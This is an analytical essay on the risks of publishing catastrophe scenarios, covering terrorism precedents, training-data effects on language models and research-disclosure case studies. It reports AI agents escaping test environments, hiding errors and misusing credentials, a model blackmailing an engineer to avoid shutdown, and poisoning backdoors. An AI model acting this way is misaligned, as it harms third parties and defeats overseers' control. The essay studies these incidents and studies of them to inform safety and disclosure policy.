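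So far these grades cover only the years before the catastrophe. The story's early steps have turned out roughly right, which makes the later ones more probable but doesn't show that a superintelligence will escape control. A 2026 scorecard of another set of AI forecasts, *Situational Awareness* (2026), similarly left the largest claims ungraded because their dates hadn't arrived. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project (2026) titled an update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Readers will soon be able to check this renewed forecast.

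### What people imagined in 2023 and what agents did in 2026

OpenAI's 2023 challenge can now be compared with some real failures. In July 2026 the company's agents escaped from a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the technology news site CTech. In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases under a new reporting framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In these cases, unreleased models hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online during training and evaluation (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). In October OpenAI disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Reuters reported in December 2026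 that Anthropic had also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

None of the nine published winning titles from the 2023 challenge describes anything like this. They concern what people might do with AI, as do the entries about persuasion, the theme that roughly 70 per cent of entrants emphasised. But the entrants weren't at fault. OpenAI had asked them about deliberate misuse, not about accidents or agents acting on their own. A different brief might have produced more relevant answers:

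> Nobody involved meant any harm. An AI agent was given an ordinary task, and a week later it had damaged another organisation's computers. Explain, step by step, how this happened.

OpenAI reports that Irregular, a company testing one of its models, mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. The model attacked a real website, which it mistook for part of the simulation. Film writers would be unlikely to start a disaster story with a misconfigured test, but an engineer who runs such tests might easily think of one.

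Specialists had already imagined some of this. When OpenAI announced the challenge, its list of catastrophic risks included autonomous replication and adaptation (AI systems copying themselves and surviving without human help). This is more extreme than anything in the disclosed cases, but it does treat the AI itself as a source of danger. "AI 2027" came closer in 2025, when it described a model that hid evidence of having failed at a task. It predicted this only in a few staged demonstrations, whereas the 2026 cases occurred during companies' ordinary training and testing.

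OpenAI also had more direct warnings. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a company statement saying that it had seen "early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways" before the Hugging Face breach and had reported them. The company added that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. According to Forlini, OpenAI rated two of the cases disclosed in October as critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. A scenario about runaway agents would have helped most if it had led the company to monitor its tests more closely, so that staff noticed the first agent to leave a test.

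## Evidence on what happens when scenarios spread

A warning that reaches defenders may also reach people who want to cause the harm. Attackers seldom explain where they got their ideas, so the evidence is patchy. It includes a message from al-Qaeda, some studies of imitation and an accidental release of official scenarios. Scenarios can now reach language models too, and researchers can test the effects on models much more easily than the effects on attackers.

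### A message found in Kabul

On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote a message to Muhammad Atef, its military chief, about biological and chemical weapons. He had been reading about them, and wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed such weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying aloud that they were simple to make. The next month the two men started a weapons programme. The message was found on two computers that Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought in Kabul after the US-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The seller claimed they came from Atef's office.

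Al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 to show how little anthrax could devastate a city. George Tenet, then CIA director, thought al-Qaeda's interest came from the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

The message is good evidence of an attention hazard, because the information was already public and al-Zawahiri said the warnings made him notice it. But the general idea wasn't new to al-Qaeda. It had had a committee for weapons of mass destruction since the early 1990s, and in 1998 Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. The warnings probably made al-Qaeda's leaders more interested in one of several options they already had.

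The leaders also committed little to the programme. Its budget was $2,000 to $4,000, whereas the 9/11 Commission estimated that the September 11 plot cost $400,000 to $500,000. The first scientist they recruited, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, had to abandon his laboratory in Kandahar after the invasion. A scientist in Indonesia refused to help him start again, and Malaysian police arrested the former captain in December 2001.

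Al-Qaeda therefore had the idea for about two and a half years without producing a weapon. This suggests that knowing of an idea is far from being able to carry it out, at least for a poorly funded group that couldn't recruit the right specialists. But the invasion cut the work short, and a US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further ahead than intelligence agencies had believed. We also can't tell from one message how often warnings have this effect, since nobody recorded the warnings that al-Qaeda ignored.

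### Imitation of publicised attacks

In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, Towers and colleagues (2015) used a statistical model of contagion to estimate that each mass killing with guns in the United States raised the chance of another for about 13 days and led to at least 0.3 more on average. They found no significant effect for shootings with at least three victims but not necessarily many deaths, which get less national coverage. This difference is consistent with news reports causing imitation, but they didn't measure what any attacker had read. In *Mass Killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, Lankford and Tomek (2018) found that clusters of mass killings in that period could have arisen by chance.

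Imitation may depend on an attack's success as well as its publicity. In *The Contagiousness of Aircraft Hijacking* (1986), the sociologist Robert Holden found that successful American hijackings from 1968 to 1972 led to more attempts of the same kind, but failed ones did not. If attackers mainly copy methods that have worked, an untried scenario should attract fewer imitators than a real attack.

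Fiction can still inspire imitation. In *The Doomsday Flight*, a 1966 American television film written by Rod Serling, a man extorts money from an airline with a bomb threat. Airlines received similar threats after it was shown, and in 1971 an extortionist used the idea to get A$500,000 from Qantas, although there was no bomb on the plane. Making a threat is much easier than destroying an aircraft, so the film is evidence mainly about plots that require little skill. If ideas from the US Army's Hollywood sessions did end up in films, people would be most likely to imitate the simple ones.

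### Official scenarios on a Hawaii website

In 2005 Hawaii's civil defence department accidentally made a full set of official scenarios public when it posted a draft of the National Planning Scenarios online for firefighters, police and other emergency workers to comment on. The draft described 15 disasters, mostly terrorist attacks, with estimates of deaths and economic damage. A presidential directive had asked for the scenarios in December 2003 to help state and local officials prepare.

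According to the Star-Bulletin's *Terror contingency plans yanked off state Web site* (2005), the draft went up in late November 2004 and stayed online for more than three months, including two months after the comment period ended. Hawaii removed it in March at the request of the Department of Homeland Security. Michael Chertoff, the homeland security secretary, called the posting a mistake. Hawaiian officials replied that the department had sent the material by ordinary email and that nothing was marked confidential. The department at first thought several states had posted the draft, but a further check found that only Hawaii had.

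The New York Times then reported the posting, and the Associated Press' *Security Report Outlines Terror Scenarios* (2005) described several of the scenarios and gave their projected death tolls. Cryptome, a website that publishes restricted documents, posted copies of the planning papers, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *DHS Planning Better* (2005) noted. Hawaii took the draft down while news of it was reaching many more people.

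No public account links an attack to the document, but this is only mildly reassuring. The scenarios named no locations, and a spokesman told the Associated Press that the department planned to publish the report in the coming months anyway. Most of the threats were also familiar to specialists, and probably to serious attackers. The incident shows how easily an organiser can lose control of scenarios when it sends them to many offices without marking them. It provides little evidence of what would happen if someone leaked a scenario that no attacker had thought of.

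### Cheap ideas and hard execution

When people accused Schneier of helping terrorists, he replied that ideas are plentiful and carrying them out is hard. The record of chemical and biological terrorism mostly supports him. Aum Shinrikyo had tens of thousands of followers, including scientists, and access to hundreds of millions of dollars, but its attack on crowded subway trains killed 13 people. Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and a large population to tax, but its chemical weapons were weaker than those used in the First World War.

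Simple methods of attack have often killed more people than complicated ones. According to the FBI, the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, one of the country's leading biological weapons researchers. In 2016 a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. Attackers who can choose a simple method have little reason to try a novelist's complicated scenario.

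This argument is weaker if AI makes execution easier. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram for a study published in July 2026. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, though not for weapons of mass destruction. The same month, the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism published tests of 27 AI models and judged that about a third gave real help with planning or making such weapons. The tests did not measure whether anyone could use the answers. That summer, Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian, who study terrorism and AI, described terrorists as capable adopters of technology but not pioneers.

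The danger of an idea depends on how many people can carry it out. Suppose that a published scenario leads ten people to attempt an attack. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.01. If AI raises that chance to one in 50, the expected number rises to 0.2. An organiser who decided years ago that a scenario was safe to publish because hardly anyone could act on it should therefore reconsider.

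### How scenarios enter training data

Companies begin training a language model by collecting an enormous amount of text, much of it from public web pages. Software removes duplicates and poor-quality pages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage of similar training on selected documents. In post-training, they teach the model to answer questions, follow rules and solve problems.

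A scenario on a public website can enter a model's training data during pretraining, along with news reports and forum discussions about it. The model may learn hazardous facts that it can later give to users. It may also learn from stories about AI how an AI is supposed to behave, and some researchers fear this could make the stories come true.

Publishing a scenario can also spoil it as a test, since a model trained on it may recognise the situation. For this reason, when Anthropic studied why its models had resorted to blackmail in a fictional test, it experimented on models whose pretraining ended before it published the test.

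### Whether stories about bad AI produce bad AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For two others, they added invented documents, such as news articles and film summaries, in which an AI faced a difficult choice and behaved badly for one model and well for the other. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text. For a fourth model, they used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with stories about malign machines, which cut about 9 per cent of the pretraining data.

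The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning contrary to what the model's developers would want. In one situation, taken from a passage in "AI 2027", the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to itself. The invented documents covered situations from articles but not those from a textbook.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
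|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 45% | 40% |
| **With stories of bad AI** | 51% | 40% |
| **With most AI discussion removed** | 31% | 22% |
| **With stories of good AI** | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent doesn't mean that the stories made a well-behaved model misbehave. They also had no effect on the textbook questions. The stories of good AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. But there were about 2,800 of these stories for every article question, far more than any natural debate about AI would produce.

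Post-training further reduced how often the models chose misaligned actions. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained on stories about good AI did so 9 per cent of the time. The model trained on text about bad AI also behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They had the resources for only one training run per model, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

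*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes a test of the same documents on a larger model, similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. Researchers compared three versions of the model, one trained on 230,000 documents about good AI, one on 230,000 about bad AI and one on neither. All three then had reasoning training but no safety training. On the multiple-choice questions, the versions came out in the expected order, with smaller gaps than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the documents about good AI and those about bad AI usually led to similar behaviour, and on one test the version trained on documents about bad AI did better. When the versions worked as agents, they did not differ significantly on average.

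Anthropic's evidence points more strongly towards fiction as a cause. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that in a test where an AI could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time. In the technical version, also called *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that safety training had mostly covered conversations, not situations where the model acts on its own, and that in those situations the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, most likely from science fiction. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude.

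Training a model on stories of admirable AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the model hadn't just memorised the right answer. This shows that fiction can improve behaviour. How much science fiction contributed to the blackmail remains an inference, because nobody removed it and trained the model again. Training on a small set of conversations in which the model advised people on ethical dilemmas worked even better. A company can therefore do a lot to correct its models without any change in what novelists write.

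Later training can also undo good influences. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models choose ships for imaginary trade routes. They midtrained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules, then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13 per cent, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

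The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", has answered critics who say that such scenarios could cause the misbehaviour they describe. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* accepts that the effect can happen. It cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which invented documents describing Claude as a cheat made the model cheat more, though most kinds of post-training greatly reduced the tendency. It also argues that one more story would make little difference, and that companies could simply leave such stories out of training.

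The experiments support the writers on quantity. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of stories, equivalent to around 200,000 scenarios of 20,000 words (about 27,000 tokens) each. But a few documents can sometimes matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 planted documents could make models of various sizes produce gibberish whenever they saw a particular phrase, though this was a narrow response to a deliberate trick rather than a change in the models' character.

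An ordinary scenario about AI therefore seems unlikely to make future models noticeably worse. Scenarios that explain how an AI could avoid supervision deserve more care, because the danger is in the skills a model could learn from them, not the characters it might imitate. For example, according to Tice and colleagues, detailed discussions of how companies monitor a model's reasoning could help it work out when someone is watching. Adding cheerful stories may also have risks. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an openly speculative essay, suggests that more capable models could come to mistrust the people who invented them.

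### Removing hazardous text

Filtering works better against technical knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, also trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. They used a language model to list terms from about 24,000 scientific documents and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. Their strictest filter discarded every flagged document, 8.4 per cent of the pretraining collection. A milder version used a second program to keep harmless documents in the last part of training. This checking used less than 1 per cent of the computing power of training.

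The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a test of threat-related biology, with no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects. Attackers can usually undo a downloadable model's safeguards within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The test measured knowledge as a proxy for dangerous ability, so it doesn't show how much harder filtering would make an attack.

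Filtering can't stop a model with web search from finding a scenario that is still online, and the filtered models performed well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. The researchers point out that in such cases a person could use the search tool without the model. A filter that relies on a list of known technical terms would probably also miss a new scenario written in everyday language.

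Censors can use the same methods. The paper *Position* (2026) compares these methods with the keyword lists that Chinese companies use to keep forbidden subjects out of their models. It adds that filtering a public dataset can affect other developers who train on it without knowing what is missing. Filtering may also deprive defenders of a useful source. A possible compromise is to separate the knowledge instead of deleting it. In 2026 Anthropic described a method that puts hazardous knowledge in parts of a model that a developer can switch on or off, which might let the developer give access only to vetted users.

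### Keeping a prompt confidential

An organiser who keeps scenarios off the web can still disclose them by using a hosted model, which runs on a company's computers. The company may have a record of both the questions and the answers. It could train a later model on them, its staff could read them, or an intruder could steal them. Two disputes in autumn 2026 show how hard it is for an outsider to find out whether any of this has happened.

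In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't access them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

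The other dispute concerns OpenAI's solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, also published that September. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work. It also says the prompts Buckmaster gave its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

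Neither case shows that a company used somebody's prompts. Researchers working on the same problem often reach the same result independently. Buckmaster's complaint is that OpenAI heard about the work, which can happen through ordinary gossip. But the companies hold the records that could show whether prompts were used, so users have to trust what the companies tell them.

A collector of dangerous scenarios would be in a worse position than these researchers. Scientists who suspect a leak can claim credit by describing their work in public, but a collector who complained in public would draw attention to the scenario. AI companies also screen prompts for misuse, and a question about how to cause a catastrophe is more likely than most to be flagged for an employee to read. Collectors can avoid this by running a downloadable model on their own computers.

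## Cases in which researchers found a dangerous possibility and had to decide what to publish

Researchers sometimes find a dangerous idea in their own work and must decide what to publish, as someone who has collected scenarios must. Four of these decisions are fairly well documented.

| Case | Who found it | Who heard first | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poisoned milk, 2005** | A Stanford professor and a doctoral student | US health and homeland security officials | Nothing of substance |
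| **Toxic molecules, 2022** | A drug-discovery company | Experts at a Swiss conference on weapons control | The molecules and part of the method |
| **Mirror bacteria, 2024** | 38 scientists from many fields | The scientists who joined the analysis | Little, as far as is known |
| **Paraphrase Project, 2025** | Microsoft scientists | A few people at a workshop, then DNA suppliers and officials | Hazardous data and code, except from vetted researchers |

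### The milk paper

Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford, and Yifan Liu, a doctoral student, modelled what would happen if terrorists poisoned the US milk supply. In September 2004 Wein presented the findings to the government's assistant secretary for public health preparedness and several homeland security officials, according to Rigoglioso (2005), writing for Stanford's business school. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences then accepted a paper on the model and planned to publish it on 25 May 2005.

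The US health department objected to the paper. Assistant secretary Stewart Simonson called it a "road map for terrorists" in a letter quoted in Progressive Grocer's *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry*. He was particularly worried about its detailed account of weak points in the supply chain. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) and *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all* (McCook) report that the journal postponed publication to consider the objection, then released the paper on 28 June without substantive changes.

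The delay did little to keep the idea secret. Wein had described the scenario in a New York Times essay that May, and the delay added to the controversy, according to the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*. For about a month, anyone following the news knew that the government considered the paper useful to terrorists.

Bruce Alberts, president of the National Academy of Sciences, defended the decision to publish in an editorial. In a passage quoted in Fox News' *Report terrorists may target milk supply*, he said that the information a terrorist would need was already available online. He also argued that publication would alert the public and state governments, who could help the federal government get every milk processor to adopt safer pasteurisation.

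Alberts and Simonson were talking about different hazards. Alberts looked at each fact separately and found it on the web, while Simonson objected to the way the paper combined the facts. Someone who can look up any fact still has to know which ones matter, so "it's all online" is a good answer to a data hazard but a weak answer to an attention hazard.

Even if attackers would learn nothing from the paper, defenders could still gain from it. Federal officials had known about the findings for nine months, so publication mainly informed state governments, companies and voters. Their knowledge mattered because the safeguards were voluntary. Wein wanted the government to make the safeguards compulsory and estimated that they would add about one cent to the price of a half-gallon of milk. He complained that neither the industry nor the government had taken the threat seriously enough.

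Voters could have demanded this without the paper's figures, once they knew there was a serious weakness and a cheap remedy. The journal could have published a shorter version and given officials the full one, but other scientists would then have had trouble checking the model. That mattered because the model may have been out of date. Rigoglioso reports that processors had changed their pasteurisation since 2001, so the paper's estimates of harm may have been too high.

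A health department spokesman complained that his department, not the Academy, would have to deal with any consequences, according to HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*. Nobody is known to have tried to poison the milk supply this way since, but such attacks are so rare that their absence is weak evidence that publication was safe.

### A drug company asked to think about misuse

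The second case began with an invitation that closely resembled a request for scenarios. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, runs a conference on new technologies that might affect weapons treaties. In 2020 it invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that uses AI to look for new medicines, to talk about how such software could be misused. In their 2022 commentary, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins wrote of such misuse: "The thought had never previously struck us".

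To prepare the talk, the company set its software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Overnight, it generated 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. Ekins, the chief executive, and Urbina, a senior scientist, wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. They didn't narrow down the list, and they didn't make or test any of the molecules, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

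The authors then removed some details, and Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the text before submission. The journal Science turned it down. Nature Machine Intelligence accepted it, but its editor and reviewers, who could see the withheld details, cut more. After five months of this process, the journal accidentally published the article before telling the authors, who found out when blogs picked it up, according to the company's post *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*. To make up for the mistake, the journal made the article free to read for a month, which gave it a wider audience.

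The cuts could offer only limited protection because the company had used public data and software similar to programs that anyone can download. The most useful thing an attacker could learn was that the approach seemed to work, which the authors had written the article to report. They thought this was worth the risk because too many companies and universities use similar software for them to warn each one privately. There was also no single flaw to repair. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) lists their proposals, which include ethical training for students, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and access to models through a controlled online service.

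Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that what seems possible in theory often fails in practice, and that new controls could be premature. Making a weapon takes much more than a list of predicted molecules. If this means the finding was not as dangerous as it appeared, the warning was also less valuable.

The article reached people who could act on it. Ekins lists a White House briefing, a talk to the Australia Group (countries that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials) and a phone call from the FBI. Strangers also emailed to ask for the molecules, and the company refused. None of this shows that publishing made anyone safer, and Ekins is unsure about the decision. On a later slide, he wrote that publishing increased engagement with the problem, "but should it have even happened?"

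### Ten months of quiet repairs

Microsoft's scientists found a problem that a fairly small number of organisations could fix. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, was preparing for an October workshop on AI and biology. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether AI could redesign a toxic protein so that it might still work but would get past the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders. In computer tests involving four suppliers, almost all the redesigned versions got through, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*.

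The web page *The Paraphrase Project* lists an initial report by Wittmann and Horvitz dated 27 October 2023. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, held their paper at a workshop and told them, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

They took the advice and followed a practice from computer security, in which people who discover a flaw keep it confidential until there is a fix. For ten months they worked privately with DNA suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. The Microsoft scientists acted as a red team and produced difficult examples, while the makers of the screening software improved it. The improved software caught almost all the potentially hazardous designs. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been toxic.

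Over several weeks, the team then discussed with government agencies and outside experts how much to publish. Some people wanted full openness so that others could reproduce and extend the work, and some wanted to say as little as possible. The team first sent Science a cautious version, which the journal rejected as too vague for anyone to reproduce. Horvitz told The Tech that he wasn't surprised, because the team had left out details to stop malicious people from reproducing the work.

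Their solution was a form of tiered access, run by a nonprofit called the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how it works:

1. **Sorting.** The data and code are in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and the most important software.
2. **Application.** A researcher who wants more than the published paper applies to IBBIS, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use.
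3. **Review.** A committee of biosecurity experts checks that the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work.
4. **Agreement.** An approved researcher signs terms suited to the request, including a promise not to pass the material on.
5. **Release.** IBBIS then provides the data.
6. **Later changes.** The rules allow the material to become public if the danger subsides, and name a way to hand it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes.

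Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for all this indefinitely. Science published the paper on 2 October 2025, about two years after the workshop. Microsoft believes Science is the first leading scientific journal to formally endorse tiered access for an information hazard.

The system's main weakness is that the committee can check a person's credentials more easily than their motives. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001, was a leading specialist and might well have passed such a check. IBBIS also can't take back knowledge once it has shared it. Still, these risks are smaller than those of posting everything online, and ordinary readers can learn what the problem was from the public paper.

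Microsoft and IBBIS do not appear to have published how many people have applied, how many the committee has refused or how long its decisions take. The committee may be checking too little if it has refused hardly anyone, and a year-long wait for a decision would make the paper almost as hard to reproduce as the version that Science rejected.

In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) found that the repaired screening software was effective, though two of the four cases required further upgrades. Horvitz still urged the development of other approaches.

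AI may make it harder to protect a finding by withholding code. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (October 2026) describes a test of whether agents can do this from limited published information. If they can, a description detailed enough for a journal may also be enough to recreate a tool that its developers kept private. Access committees would then be protecting much less than they think. However, an agent can't recover experimental measurements that a paper leaves out just by writing better code.

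Others are proposing similar systems anyway. *A framework for managed access to biological AI tools*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends basing access to each tool on its level of risk. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a paper in *Science*, proposes restricting a narrow set of pathogen data and leaving almost everything else open.

### Mirror bacteria

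Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses the same form of each main building block. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet, but some scientists had hoped to, partly out of curiosity and partly because such bacteria might help manufacture medicines.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that these bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and might escape the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could then spread widely and do irreversible harm. Some of the scientists had long aimed to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most of the group had doubted at first that the danger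 was serious. They worked through the evidence together before publishing an article in Science and a technical report of about 300 pages.

Unusually, the technical report explains why it was published. It acknowledges that it draws attention to a potentially destructive development and that publicity isn't always the best way to deal with a threat, then gives two reasons for publishing in this case.

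The first reason to publish is to prevent accidents and well-meant research. Scientists were already working towards mirror life with money from several funders, and would probably have succeeded eventually if nobody had objected. Some of the most dangerous modifications would have looked like ordinary improvements to people who didn't know the risks. Secrecy would have kept those risks from the people most likely to create mirror bacteria.

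The second reason concerns deliberate misuse. The authors estimated that success within a decade would take many skilled scientists and a large budget, an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project. A malicious group couldn't manage this alone, so it would depend on advances made by people who meant no harm. If those people avoid a few critical steps, the task stays difficult. Publication would therefore do a lot to prevent unwitting help while giving an attacker little it could use in the near future. Waiting would have been worse, because scientific progress was gradually making the task easier.

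This is a strong argument for publishing something, but the idea will stay public and the obstacles may not last. In a 2025 article in Think Global Health, two of the authors thought mirror bacteria could become possible within 10 to 30 years. An extremist who can do nothing with the idea now may be able to do more in 2045. The argument relies on governments and scientists maintaining the obstacles until then, which nobody can guarantee.

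The authors may also have published more than they needed to. To recommend controls on particular components, they had to say which ones mattered most, and that could help someone plan how to build the bacteria. But a short warning would probably not have persuaded scientists to give up a research goal, since most of the authors had needed convincing themselves. Earlier warnings had lacked a thorough analysis and had not stopped the research. The authors could have compromised by publishing the evidence of harm in full and giving only vetted readers the analysis of how someone might build the bacteria.

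Some scientists may worry more about the restrictions than about the publicity. Mirror-image molecules can't reproduce and may be useful as medicines. Adamala and colleagues recommended no new limits on most work with these molecules and wanted most research on synthetic cells to continue, but they wanted to prevent anyone from producing a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. The difficult decisions will be about work between these extremes, and the two authors acknowledged in Think Global Health that nobody had settled where to draw the line or how to enforce it.

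The early response was encouraging. The same article reports that, to the authors' knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined the authors in stating that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks. The organisers planned conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and the US National Academies began an independent study.

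These reports come from people who campaigned for the change, and they may not know of every project. Even so, scientists dropping a goal they had worked towards is a more concrete result than the invitations and media coverage that followed the toxic-molecule report. Dropping the goal was probably easier because few people were doing the work, its benefits were modest and nobody had yet built a business on it.

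### Why the decisions differed

Whether to wait before publishing depends mainly on whether a private warning can get the problem fixed. Suppose that a newly found weakness has a 0.1 per cent chance each month of leading to an attack while it is secret, because someone may discover it independently, and a 0.5 per cent chance once it is public. If private repairs take 10 months and public pressure would cut this to five, the total risk before the repair is about

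- 10 × 0.1 = 1 per cent with secrecy
- 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 per cent with immediate publication.

Waiting is safer. But if the people who know about the weakness have little reason to hurry and would take five years to fix it, secrecy carries a risk of about 60 × 0.1 = 6 per cent, and publishing is safer. The numbers are invented, but the first calculation resembles the Paraphrase Project, where suppliers were willing to repair their software. Wein believed the milk supply was more like the second.

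No fix was available for the toxic-molecule problem, so delaying publication would have achieved little unless the researchers had used the time to warn other developers. The best protection against mirror bacteria is not to create them. Adamala and colleagues thought medicines and other countermeasures were very unlikely to stop the bacteria from spreading through the environment. Protection therefore depended on everyone who might create the bacteria, and the researchers couldn't brief all of those people in private.

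The mirror-bacteria case also had the strongest reason for publicity, because well-meaning scientists were heading towards the danger. This hardly applied to the milk paper, since poisoning the milk supply would have to be deliberate. The toxic-molecule case was in between, because drug companies did not want to design poisons but were building and sharing software that could do it.

Defenders also needed very different amounts of detail. DNA suppliers needed actual examples to repair their software, while the public needed only a sentence or two. Drug companies mainly needed to know that misuse was possible. Scientists interested in mirror life needed a lot of evidence about the harm but little detail on how to build the bacteria. In the milk case, regulators and processors needed to know where the weak points were, while voters needed to know only that they existed. A single published paper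 gives all these readers the same information, so the Paraphrase team ended up with several tiers.

### Three recommendations tested

Lewis and colleagues drew on three earlier disputes to make three recommendations for biological research: judge the hazard before doing the work, consider how much the information would help both good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. Three of the four decisions described here came after these recommendations, so they are a modest test of the advice.

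**Researchers should judge the hazard before they start.** This would have been easy in all four cases, because the researchers were deliberately looking for ways that something could go wrong. It is much harder for scientists who are not looking for hazards. Lewis and colleagues discuss Australian researchers who were looking for a way to control mice and unexpectedly made a mouse virus that killed vaccinated animals. Misuse was the subject of Ekins and Urbina's talk, yet they worried about having crossed a line only after seeing the results. Microsoft's team also had a paper ready to circulate before an official advised against it. Ekins now advises people to weigh benefits and risks before they start and to ask whether they should do the work at all.

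The recommendation is therefore sound, but people who go looking for hazards need more specific advice. They know that a successful search will produce something dangerous, so they need to decide in advance when to stop, whom to tell first and who can help fix the problem. Participants in a 2025 workshop on computational biology also suggested assessing risks early, according to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025).

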